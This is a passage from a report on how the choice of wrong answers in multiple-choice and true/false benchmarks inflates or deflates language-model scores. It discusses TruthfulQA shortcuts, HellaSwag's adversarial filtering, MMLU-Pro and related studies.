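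The adversarial scores may also be too low. DeepSeek-V3 wrote its wrong answers from a description, without seeing the video, so some of them could be true. Choosing the answers that best match the video makes true ones more likely to be included, because a true answer usually matches well. Zhang and colleagues inspected the new options but didn't run a study with human test-takers. The shortcut clearly accounts for some of the 79.6% score, but nobody knows how much of the fall to 50.4% comes from questions with more than one correct answer.

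### Borrowed answers and written ones

Wrong answers borrowed from other questions can be as easy to reject as "Ballet" was for the question about a European country, but they can be much harder to reject when every question in the test has the same kind of answer.

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested this with an exam for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 four-option items with correct answers to other questions from the same area of law, matched by type and length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.2% with the original distractors and 74.6% with the borrowed ones. The difference is about nine items and may be due to chance, but the borrowed answers didn't produce a large increase like the one from city names.

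One reason may be that the borrowed answers are all real statements of law, while some of the original wrong answers use wording that no statute would. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong answer is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the legal phrase could choose the correct answer without reading the question.

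With the question hidden, Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.6% on the original options and 16.8% on the new ones. Chance is 25%, so the new options still contained a clue, but it now led the model away from the key. Ovcharov notes that anyone who knew this could exploit it by avoiding the options the model prefers. Ovcharov also tried borrowing the answers most similar to the question or to the key, but found no rule that brought the hidden-question score to chance.

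Model-written distractors could introduce another kind of clue. Ovcharov had Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 items and used a second model to check that they were wrong. With the question hidden, Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.1% with its own distractors and 27.4% with the human-written ones. It may have recognised its own writing, but the margins of error overlap, so the result is a reason for caution and doesn't establish an effect.

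Hangya and colleagues compared random distractors with model-written ones, which they call "smart" distractors, on the same questions. They wanted to know whether a multiple-choice test that takes little compute could track a model's progress on open-ended questions during training. They tested eight models of 1 to 7 billion parameters at several points in training, scoring each option separately. They report correlations with the open-ended results instead of raw accuracies, so their study doesn't show how many points the random distractors added.

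Both versions tracked the open-ended results almost equally well. On trivia questions, the average correlation over a model's training was 0.87 with smart distractors and 0.86 with random ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it was 0.71 with both. Hangya and colleagues also ranked the eight trivia models by their average scores. The random version gave the same order as the open-ended test, and the smart version had a rank correlation of 0.90 with that order.

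High correlations don't rule out inflated scores. If random distractors added 20 points to every score, the correlation with the open-ended results would stay the same. A test can therefore exaggerate what a model knows and still show when it is improving, as long as the scores don't get too close to the maximum. On GSM8K, however, even with smart distractors, the multiple-choice scores rose quickly early in training, then levelled off and didn't reflect a later jump in the open-ended scores. Hangya and colleagues suspect that the distractors were too easy.

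Which kind of distractor worked better also depended on model size. The random version had the higher average correlation for models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, by 0.06, and the smart version had the higher one for models of about 7 billion, by 0.02. Hangya and colleagues suggest that random options can still mislead weak models because those models make larger mistakes, while stronger models make smaller mistakes, so only plausible options can mislead them. The differences are small and come from only one random draw of distractors.

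### Choosing dissimilar distractors on purpose

At least one benchmark deliberately uses dissimilar distractors. In *AssoCiAm*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show models a picture of a cloud, beach or waterfall shaped like a familiar object and ask what it looks like. They chose distractors "as dissimilar as possible from the correct answer" to avoid a second correct answer, because a round cloud might look like several of the options.

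They measured the similarity between the outlines of the objects and used an optimisation algorithm to choose the distractors that minimised

(average similarity to the key) + λ × (variance of the similarities among all the options)

The number λ sets the weight of the variance term, which is meant to stop the key from being the odd one out. Because of this term, the distractors chosen aren't always the least similar ones available.

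The method did prevent questions from having a second correct answer. In a test whose pool included deliberately confusable objects, random selection put at least one ambiguous distractor in 9.6% of four-option sets and 18% of ten-option sets, while the algorithm put none in sets of either size.

The dissimilar distractors in *AssoCiAm* didn't lead to high scores. On the four-option questions, the best model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, scored 53.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 44.3%. Three human experts got every question right on a sample of the benchmark. These models are old, but their results show a limit on the effect. A model can rule out a city name by its topic or type. But in *AssoCiAm*, every option is a familiar thing and the distractors were chosen for their different shapes, so a model that can't recognise the shape in the picture gets little help from that difference.

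The low scores are informative because all the scores are close to upper bounds for the pool of objects Liu and colleagues used, though they don't describe them that way.

On a subset of the four-option questions, human experts replaced only the distractors, using other things that the picture could reasonably be said to resemble. Most models' scores fell towards 25%. The new options were just as correct as the key, so the lower scores didn't mean that the models were worse at recognising shapes.

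## True/false and two-option tests

A two-option item has only one wrong answer, so ruling it out raises a guesser's chance of being correct from 50% to 100%. On a four-option item, ruling out one wrong answer raises that chance only from 25% to about 33%. True/false tests have the same weakness because each false statement contains a single wrong answer.

The high chance rate makes this worse, because only scores between 50% and 100% are left for measuring knowledge. With two options, the correction for guessing turns a raw score a into 2a − 1, so each point that an easy distractor adds to the raw score adds two points to the corrected score, compared with 1.33 points when there are four options.

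True/false and two-option tests are the most sensitive to the choice of a single wrong answer. But if a builder makes all the distractors easier at once, a four-option score can rise further because it starts lower. In the earlier example, where the chance of recognising each distractor as wrong rose from 50% to 90%, the four-option score rose by 39 points. With two options, it would rise by 20 points, from 75% to 95%.

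### One item, three pairs

Suppose the question in a four-option item is "What causes scurvy?" The correct answer is "a lack of vitamin C", and the wrong answers are "a lack of vitamin D", "a mosquito bite" and "a thunderstorm". To make a true/false pair, test builders need only one of the wrong answers. Whichever one they choose, the true statement is "A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy."

| Distractor used | False statement | Knowledge that is enough to reject it |
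|---|---|---|
| Least similar | A thunderstorm causes scurvy | Scurvy is a disease, and weather doesn't cause it |
| Random draw | A mosquito bite causes scurvy | Scurvy comes from a poor diet |
| Most similar | A lack of vitamin D causes scurvy | Which vitamin is missing |

Someone who knows that scurvy is a vitamin deficiency, but not which vitamin is involved, has to guess between the two vitamins on the four-option item. This person averages 50%, or 33% after the correction for guessing. If the builder shows the correct answer beside just one distractor, the same person scores 100% when the distractor is the thunderstorm or the mosquito bite, and averages 50% when it is vitamin D. With the distractor drawn at random from the three, the average is 83%, or 67% corrected. The corrected score doubles, although the question, the distractors and the person's knowledge have not changed.

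A training experiment in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used different kinds of wrong answers to train an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the encoder scored 0.705 when trained with answers to other questions and 0.759 when trained with wrong answers to the same question. The paper's explanation is that topic alone often separates answers to different questions, so the encoder has less need to learn the facts.

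### Changing only the false cases

POPE, a yes/no test for models that take images, makes it possible to measure the effect directly. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced it to find out whether models report objects that aren't in a picture. Each question asks whether the picture contains a certain object. As *RePOPE* (2025) explains, the test has three versions, with the same pictures and the same questions whose correct answer is "yes". The random version picks absent objects at random. The popular version uses the absent objects that are most common in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, such as a fork where there is a plate.

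*CoLLaVO* (2024) reports results for seven older models. InstructBLIP scored 88.6% on the random version, 82.8% on the popular one and 72.1% on the adversarial one. It answered 95.1% of the "yes" questions correctly in all three versions, so the whole fall came from the "no" questions. Its accuracy on those, calculated from the published figures, was 82%, 70% and 49%. Some of this fall could come from labelling errors, because an object that usually appears with the others is more likely to be in the picture but unlabelled.

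The order of the models changed too. InstructBLIP came first on the random version and third on the adversarial one, behind CoLLaVO, which scored about 87% on all three versions. Another model, LLaVA, answered "yes" to nearly everything, so it scored about 50% on every version, and a different choice of absent objects could not have changed its score much.

### Comparing two answers and judging one

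A two-option question requires choosing the better of two answers, while a true/false question requires deciding whether one answer is good enough to accept, which takes a threshold as well as knowledge. Someone who knows only that scurvy is a vitamin deficiency might accept both vitamin statements or reject both. If the test pairs the true vitamin statement with the thunderstorm statement, accepting both vitamin statements leads to a score of 100% and rejecting both leads to 50%.

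In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models that pick the right option can judge each option on its own. They kept only the multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then turned each option into a separate true/false question. On the questions from MMLU, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the correct answers but rejected only 73.0% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the correct answers and rejected only 41.7% of the wrong ones.

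Wang and colleagues suggest that models choose the "least incorrect" option without identifying the others as wrong. In another test, they replaced the correct answer with meaningless tokens and told GPT-4o that it could reply "no answer". It did so on about 60% of the questions and chose a wrong option on most of the rest. But a general tendency to answer "yes" would also explain the true/false results, even in a model that ranks the options correctly.

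### Leaning towards "true" or "false"

People tend to answer "true". *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) found that 1,575 students answering classroom polls chose "true" 59.5% of the time on average. On average, 76.9% of answers were correct when the statement was true and 64.0% when it was false.

Language models can be biased towards "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a tendency to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in the question. This lowered accuracy on some tasks and raised it on others, depending on which errors the model had been making. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might". Most of the models favoured one answer regardless of the logic,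 some "yes" and some "no". Wording the same negation differently, such as "incorrect" or "not correct", also changed accuracy by up to 64 points.

The proportion of true statements therefore affects the score. In *SocietyBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, six models averaged 76.1 points on events that hadn't happened and 60.3 on events that had. An even mix would average 68.2. If 80% of the events hadn't happened, the average would be 72.9, with no improvement in forecasting. The benchmark keeps the mix close to even for this reason.

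### Accepting or rejecting exam distractors

Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, gave models one wrong option at a time, with a rationale for it, and asked them to accept or reject it. A model that accepted the option scored zero. The options came from their benchmark, ESTBOOK, which contains 10,576 questions from the SAT, GRE, GMAT, TOEFL and IELTS, exams used in admissions and English testing. Exam writers design the wrong options around particular mistakes. An option might be partly true, or give the result of an intermediate step in a calculation instead of the final answer.

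The models often did well on ordinary questions. On GRE sentence equivalence, where the task is to find two words that give a sentence the same meaning, GPT-5 scored 86.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82.1% when told to reason step by step, while the human testers averaged 81.5%. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude were notably less accurate when they had to judge the wrong options, and that accuracy dropped severely on questions about meaning when the wrong option was partly true. They show these results in a chart without exact figures. The models usually identified the type of problem correctly but failed when checking the option against the details of the text or the calculation.

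The result agrees with that of Wang and colleagues, but it could also reflect other factors. Every option in the test was wrong, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and one that tended to agree would have done badly regardless of its ability. The rationales may also have led models to accept options they would otherwise have rejected. Separating these explanations would require testing the same models on correct options with equally persuasive rationales, and on wrong options with none.

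### Balanced accuracy and strict scoring

A test with unequal numbers of true and false statements rewards a model for always giving the commoner answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) makes the point about checking answers. If only 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, a model has to be right more than 90% of the time to do better than accepting everything. *Balanced accuracy* removes this reward by averaging two rates:

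balanced accuracy = (share of true statements accepted + share of false statements rejected) / 2

Turning 100 four-option questions into true/false statements, one per option, produces 100 true statements and 300 false ones. *Strict scoring* gives credit for a question only if the model judges every statement made from it correctly.

| Test-taker | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Strict score |
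|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "false" | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers "true" | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Accepts 90% of true statements and rejects 80% of false ones | 82.5% | 85% | 30% to 80% |

The last test-taker makes 70 errors, 10 on true statements and 60 on false ones. The number of questions without errors can range from 30, if every error falls on a different question, to 80, if the errors all fall on the same 20 questions. If the errors are independent, the expected strict score is 0.9 × 0.8³, or about 46%.

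A poor threshold still lowers balanced accuracy. Llama 3 70B's balanced accuracy on the MMLU statements is 69%. Under the normal model of plausibility, its accuracy rates on true and false statements fit a margin of about 1.7 with a threshold set far too low, and the best threshold would raise its balanced accuracy to 80%. Averaging the two rates can also hide a lopsided result, so Hasan and colleagues report the worse of the two instead. A model that always gives the same answer then scores zero. Only nine of their 29 models beat chance on this measure.

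*Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned each multiple-choice question into a true statement based on the correct answer and a false statement based on a randomly chosen distractor, and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, the same as on a four-option item. GPT-4o's score fell from 84.7% to 59.5% on MMLU and from 96.2% to 79.6% on the Challenge part of ARC. It failed the paired version of about a third of the MMLU questions it had answered correctly as multiple choice. The distractors were no harder, since each false statement used one of the original options. The models answered without reasoning first, and newer models may lose less.

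Recent models do much better on single statements, at least on school exams. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used Vietnam's graduation exam, in which some questions consist of four true/false statements. Getting one, two, three or four right earns 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. Claude Opus 5 judged 97.3% of the statements correctly and earned 0.949 points per question. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% correctly and got all four right on 81.0% of the questions. If its errors had been independent, that share would have been about 74%, so its mistakes were somewhat clustered in the same questions. It earned slightly more per question than Claude Sonnet 5, 0.884 points against 0.881, although Sonnet judged more statements correctly.

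Strict scoring doesn't make up for easy distractors. Someone who accepts every statement about vitamins and rejects the one about the thunderstorm gets full marks on that pair without knowing which vitamin prevents scurvy.

### How TruthfulQA became guessable

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Most of its wrong answers are false beliefs that people hold, so many would be good distractors individually, but putting several in the same question caused problems.

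TruthfulQA's 817 questions were originally written for open-ended answers. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) explains that many of the reference answers were paraphrases of one another, which made it easier to recognise different wordings of the same reply. The multiple-choice version, MC1, reuses these answers, with one correct answer and usually four or five wrong ones per question. The original code scored each option separately, but later evaluators often scored the options jointly, which lets a model compare them.

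Alex Turner, a researcher who posts under the name TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed how to guess the answers with the question hidden. The method had two rules:

- **Eliminate any answer that implies another one.** Only one option can be correct. One question asks whether water can be turned into wine, and its options include "yes", "yes, by a miracle" and "yes, Jesus did it". If either of the last two were right, the plain "yes" would be right as well, so both can go.
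- **Pick the odd one out.** For a question about staring at your own reflection in a lake, one option says that nothing happens. The others say that you will drown, die, fall in or fall in love with yourself.

Turner examined 256 questions by hand. For each one, the procedure applied both rules and guessed from the options left by whichever rule eliminated more. Its expected accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing, and GPT-4 had scored 60% at its release. At least one rule worked on all but 37 of the questions. The 79.6% depends on Turner's judgments about the options, and a logical error in the labelling may have made it slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules instead, still without seeing the questions, the procedure reached 66.6%.

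Evans and colleagues released a two-option version in January 2025. For each question, they chose by hand a wrong answer that expressed the misconception and, where possible, matched the correct answer in length and format. With only two options, neither can be the odd one out, and there are no paraphrased distractors to eliminate. But *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) both report that the new version is still guessable without the question.

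### Whether models used the shortcut

A test can be exploited if some procedure scores well without the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Turner's rules prove that MC1 can be exploited, but not that models earned their published scores that way, which depends on how the models chose their answers.

Evans and colleagues looked for signs of this by running the same models on both versions. The scores were highly correlated, nearly every model did better with two options, and none did much worse. They argue that capable models should have done better on the old version if the extra options had made the answers easier to guess. They conclude that past results are "likely valid" but recommend the new version because future models might use the shortcut.

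The comparison is good evidence against heavy use of shortcuts, but it could miss moderate use, because having only two options also makes guessing easier. If a model knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest blindly, it would score about 69% on the old version and 80% on the new one. If shortcuts made half of its guesses on the old version correct, it would score 80% on both, and 11 points of inflation would go unnoticed. If its guesses were as accurate as Turner's rules, it would score 92% on the old version and drop 12 points on the new one, but Evans and colleagues saw no drop that large.

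The way evaluators prompt a model could also matter. Turner lists a score of 95.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 256 worked examples in the prompt. The examples might have taught the model the pattern in the options or helped in some other way. Evans and colleagues' comparison can't show which, because a model that ignores the shortcut when given a question alone may still learn it from examples.

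## The case for harder wrong answers

Researchers who want harder wrong answers start from the purpose of a test, which is to separate models that know something from models that don't. A wrong answer helps only if models that lack the knowledge choose it. If no model chooses an option, removing it would not change any scores.

By 2024, the leading models' scores on MMLU, a set of academic and professional questions, had bunched together. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *MMLU-Pro* that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023 and that most leading models still scored 86% to 87% a year later. GPT-4o improved on earlier models by more than 10 points on a set of hard mathematics problems, but by only about one point on MMLU. They suspected that having only three wrong answers per question let models find the right one through shortcuts, and they also blamed questions that needed little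 reasoning and questions with errors.

People who want harder distractors still set a limit on difficulty. *RRS-10K* (2026), a benchmark of unusual satellite and aerial images, asks for distractors that are plausible enough "to avoid trivial elimination" but still clearly different from the correct answer. The main disagreement is over whether a hard distractor is one that resembles the correct answer, fools a particular model, or looks like something an exam writer would produce. Some benchmark builders add more options instead.

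### Choosing the most similar wrong answers

Nearest-neighbour selection uses similarity to the correct answer as a proxy for difficulty. The benchmark builder ranks candidate answers by their embedding similarity to the correct answer, removes any that paraphrase it, and keeps the closest of the rest.

*Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) used this method for a test in which systems find the image that matches a caption. For each of 5,000 images, it compared the image's caption with all the others and kept the 24 images with the most similar captions as distractors. It compared captions instead of images because the systems have to tell the images apart using a caption. The embedding model that selected the distractors was not one of the systems being tested, so none of them had chosen its own distractors. Even so, the paper notes that the selection may favour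 systems that also work by comparing embeddings.

The step that removes paraphrases is necessary because the key's nearest neighbours include other ways of stating the key. *RzenEmbed* (2025), which trains a search model, drops a wrong answer when

similarity(wrong answer, right answer) > δ

where δ is a threshold that the builder sets. *Factorized MLLM Embeddings for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026) used a threshold of 0.99 on pairs of images. That removed 743 of 58,219 pairs in one collection and 277 of 56,776 in another, or about 1.3% and 0.5%. Both papers were preparing training data, but a test builder can apply the same rule.

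The threshold is hard to set. At 0.99 it catches near-duplicates but could miss a synonym such as "Thiamine" for "Vitamin B1". A much lower threshold would catch more synonyms but might also remove the best distractor for the scurvy question, "a lack of vitamin D", because it is so similar to the correct answer, "a lack of vitamin C".

*RRS-10K* avoids the most similar candidates. It uses an image-and-text matching model to score how well each possible answer fits the picture, ranks the answers by score, and takes distractors from the middle of the ranking. If the key is at one end, it keeps the key and removes the nearest wrong answer instead.

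Kang, Jeon and colleagues (*Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation*, 2025) provide a check on whether similar distractors are harder. They used fill-in-the-blank questions from English exams in Chinese schools and measured difficulty by how strongly six small language models favoured each distractor. They chose the six models whose scores best matched an experienced English specialist's judgments of which distractors were easy or hard. They classed the most favoured third of distractors as hard and the least favoured third as easy.

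The hard distractors had an average embedding similarity of 0.36 to the key, compared with 0.29 for the easy ones. More similar options were more tempting on average, which supports the method, but the difference is small. The exam writers' own distractors averaged 0.35, almost the same as the hard ones.

Kang and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to look for candidate wrong answers that would also be valid, and removed 21.31% of the candidates this way over three rounds. Language models had generated these candidates to fill a blank in a passage, where many words can fit, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the 1.3% above. But it shows that second correct answers can be common among plausible candidates, and that removing near-duplicates isn't enough to find them.

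### Choosing the wrong answers that fool a model

Adversarial filtering measures difficulty by a model's mistakes instead of by similarity. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to build a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. For example, a woman sits down at a piano, and the test-taker has to pick the most likely continuation. The correct answer is the real next caption, and the wrong answers come from a language model.

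People who write wrong answers tend to leave patterns in length and word choice, and a model can learn these patterns instead of learning about the world. To remove them, the researchers generated 1,023 wrong endings for each question and kept nine at a time. They then repeated these steps:

1. Split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the first group to tell real endings from generated ones.
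3. For each question in the second group, find generated endings that the classifier rates below the real one, and replace two of them with unused endings that it rates higher.
4. Make a new random split and start again, until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four simple models that used features such as length, word choice and how predictable the wording was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. "Hard" therefore meant that a simple model couldn't identify the ending as machine-written from its style. The ending could still describe something absurd, which was intended to make the questions easy for people.

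Crowdworkers then checked the results. Each worker rated the real ending and five filtered ones as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. The real ending was among the two picked 73.7% of the time, and the researchers kept those questions. People scored 88% on the finished test, and the best models scored below 60%.

BERT, a language model that Google released later the same year, scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. After training on SWAG questions, BERT scored 86.7% with the full questions, 74.8% with only the endings, and 60.4% with only the endings and their words in random order. Most of its success therefore came from clues in the endings that the simple classifier had missed.

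They then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because every generated ending contained something that gave it away. With endings from GPT, a newer language model, its accuracy fell below 30%. Filtering can only choose among the endings a language model generates, so the quality of that model limits how hard the test can become.

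HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. Its 70,000 questions are based on video captions and articles from the how-to website WikiHow. Crowdworkers again compared the real ending with five filtered ones, this time over several rounds, and the researchers replaced generated endings that the workers found realistic. These checks mattered most for the video captions. Before the checks, people scored 60% on that part and BERT scored 25.5%. On the final version, people scored 94.0% and BERT scored 51.7%. Much of the apparent difficulty had come from questions that people couldn't answer reliably either.

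On the whole HellaSwag test, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. The questions were also hard for models that had played no part in the filtering. One older model scored 59% on SWAG but 33.3% on HellaSwag. This is good evidence that filtering against one model can make a test hard for other models that are about as strong or weaker.

Filtering is less effective against models stronger than the one used to filter. When the researchers filtered the WikiHow questions with a smaller version of BERT, the full-size version scored 63%. They also estimated that reaching human performance on HellaSwag without better algorithms would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor. But GPT-4 almost exactly matched the human score about four years after HellaSwag was released, and *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists its score as 95.3%. Developers still report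 HellaSwag scores, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) lists the reports for Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 as recent examples.

Zellers and colleagues expected models to eventually solve HellaSwag, so they saw any particular set of distractors as temporary. They proposed building a new version whenever models solved the current one, using the best available models to generate and filter wrong answers. They would consider the task solved only when nobody could make another hard version.

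### Having a model write the distractors

A language model can also learn from existing exams how to write distractors. A "hard" distractor is then one that resembles the wrong answers exam writers produce. For *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) trained two versions of Llama, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 99,800 multiple-choice questions about science, law, reading comprehension and other subjects. Given a question and its correct answer, each model learned to produce the list of distractors. For new kinds of task, the prompt also included three worked examples.

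A program then checked that each list had three different distractors and that none matched the key. If a list failed, the model tried again. This check catches repeated options but not a second correct answer worded differently from the key.

Byun and Choi mainly tested whether models would rank in the same order with the new distractors as with the old ones. They replaced every distractor in MMLU with one from the 70-billion-parameter version, keeping the questions, the correct answers and the proportion of correct answers at each letter. They tested 21 models, each with no worked examples and with five, giving 42 set-ups to rank. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.94, where 1 on either measure would mean the same order.

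Those correlations are easier to reach than they look, because the models' scores ranged from no better than chance to 80%, so most pairs were far apart. Each model also tended to score about the same in both set-ups. But the order of closely matched models did change. With five worked examples, Gemma 2 27B led Qwen2.5 7B by 0.9 points on the original questions and trailed it by 2.3 with the new distractors. D-GEN's distractors are therefore good enough for telling strong models from weak ones, but not for preserving a one-point lead.

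The new distractors lowered scores by about 5 points on average, and by up to 9. Lower scores alone don't show that a test separates models better, and the gaps between models didn't generally grow. For example, the version of Qwen2.5 14B trained to follow instructions led the equivalent version of Llama 3.1 8B by 11.8 points with the original distractors and 10.8 with the new ones.

Byun and Choi also measured how uncertain three larger models were about their answers. They used entropy, as Song and Park did, but included the option the model chose. This entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one letter and 2 when all four are equally likely. For each model, they compared the exam writers' distractors with the new ones in four subject areas. The models were about as uncertain with either set. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, a rise from 0.812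 to 0.836.

People then rated distractors for 700 other items across seven kinds of task, on a scale of 1 to 5. For how well they could mislead, D-GEN's distractors scored 4.98 on maths problems and 4.42 on reading comprehension. Those from Llama 3.3 70B without the extra training scored 4.18 and 3.33, so training on exam questions improved the distractors.

D-GEN's distractors did worst on everyday cause and effect, where they scored only 3.76 for being clearly wrong. In one question, the task is to pick a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do an assignment. The keyed answer is "She made up an excuse", but one of D-GEN's distractors, "She got in trouble", is just as plausible. Many everyday questions, unlike most maths problems, have several right answers, so a model that writes plausible distractors for them will often write correct ones.

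### Adding more options

*MMLU-Pro* combined model-written distractors with a longer list of options, which leaves less to lucky guessing and makes a tempting distractor more likely.

To remove easy questions, Wang and colleagues gave MMLU to eight small models and dropped the 5,886 questions (42%) that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added harder questions from a science website and two other datasets. Of the final 12,032 questions, 57% came from MMLU.

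GPT-4-Turbo expanded each question from four options to ten, following a prompt to add six more "plausible but incorrect options". The prompt included one worked example, about the structure of the United Nations Security Council. The added options in the example mostly changed the number of members or who had a veto, such as "7 permanent members with veto power, 8 rotating members with no veto power".

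The researchers expected some of the new options to be correct, so they had a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer the questions and flag options that might be right. Experts then reviewed the flagged options and removed the correct ones. They found 2,266 such problems, including some with the original options. As a result, 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options, and the average is 9.47.

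The table compares scores on the two tests when the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3 medium | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.7% | 35.4% |

GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by 2.2 points on MMLU and by 8.9 on MMLU-Pro, as expected if harder tests separate models better. MMLU-Pro's lower chance rate explains little of the increase. After correction for guessing, the lead is still only 2.9 points on MMLU, compared with about 10 on MMLU-Pro. Scores on MMLU-Pro were also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Across 24 prompts, a model's score typically varied by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU.

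But these figures combine the effect of the added distractors with the effect of changing the questions. Removing questions that small models could answer would have lowered scores even with four options, and the new science questions needed more calculation. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro and only 1.5 on MMLU. Some of that difference may come from having more options to compare, but separating this from the change in questions would require testing models on the same questions with four options and with ten.

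After about a year and a half, MMLU-Pro, like MMLU before it, could no longer separate the top models. The highest MMLU-Pro score listed by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis is 89.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from late 2025. The next two entries both scored 89.5%. On 12,032 questions, a gap of 0.3 points is about one standard error, which is too small to rank these models.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes this as a general pattern, in which tests meant to be challenging for years reach their limit within months. One response is to add still more options. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) repeatedly added plausible options to MMLU-Pro questions, creating a variant called MMLU-Robust, to study how a model's internal activity changes as a task gets harder.

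### One hundred options

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) tested the effect of adding more options. The task was to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake in a list of otherwise correct Korean sentences. They varied the number of options from 4 to 100 but kept the same 30 incorrect sentences as the right answers. For each incorrect sentence and number of options, they ran 1,000 trials with newly drawn distractors in random order.

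The distractors came from either an easy pool, with sentences from the lower two of four difficulty levels, or a full pool, with sentences from all four. The levels depended mainly on length and grammatical complexity, so a hard distractor was a long, complicated sentence that a model might wrongly flag as containing a mistake. Every distractor had to pass three automatic spell checkers.

All five models scored at least 97.7% with four options from the easy pool. With 100 options from that pool, the two Gemini models still scored 98% or more, but HyperCLOVA X Think fell to 80.0% and EXAONE 4.0 to 71.4%. EXAONE had the second-highest score with four options, 99.8%, and the lowest with 100.

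Scores fell much further with the full pool. The last column of the table shows each model's calculated score with 99 distractors. The calculation uses the plausibility margin that matches the model's four-option score and assumes that all the distractors are equally plausible.

| Model | 4 options, full pool | 100 options, full pool | Expected with 100 options if the margin is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
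| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 76% |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 45% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 56% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31% |

The Gemini models' scores fell by about as much as the calculation predicts. Each extra sentence is another one the model can judge wrongly, so its score can fall by 13 or 26 points even if it is no worse at judging a single sentence. A.X did better than expected, possibly because some of the 30 mistakes were so easy for it to spot that extra distractors made no difference.

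HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE fell far below the prediction, so something else must have gone wrong. They chose one of the first 20 sentences in 71% and 64% of trials, although the mistake was equally likely to be in any sentence. Lee and Son conclude that these models chose by position when they couldn't identify the mistake.

The longer prompt could also have caused the collapse. To check this, the researchers added thousands of tokens of irrelevant text without changing the options. This affected the accuracy of the Gemini models and A.X fairly little. But HyperCLOVA X's accuracy with 100 options from the easy pool varied by up to 47 points depending on the added text, and English text lowered it most. Confusable sentences therefore can't fully explain its collapse.

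The experiment shows that high scores with few options can hide large differences between models. HyperCLOVA X scored 3.6 points higher than A.X with four options from the full pool, but 35 points lower with 100 options. Some of that larger gap came from how well the models handle long lists, which is a separate skill from spelling. The test also covers only 30 mistakes in a single task.

### Replacing an option with "None of the above"

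*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) makes a benchmark harder without requiring new distractors. For each question, a program deletes one option at random and adds "None of the above" at the end. If it deletes the correct answer, which happens a quarter of the time on a four-option question, "None of the above" becomes correct. Otherwise, the correct answer stays the same.

The method fails on questions that ask for the best answer instead of the only correct one. One MMLU question asks which definition best describes media convergence. If the program deletes the best definition, the second-best becomes a reasonable answer, so "None of the above" should not be marked as correct. The researchers trained a classifier to find such questions and left those questions unchanged. In a human-labelled sample, the classifier detected 98.9% of them. They made up about 20% of the questions in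 MMLU and its two variants, and fewer than 5% in the other three benchmarks.

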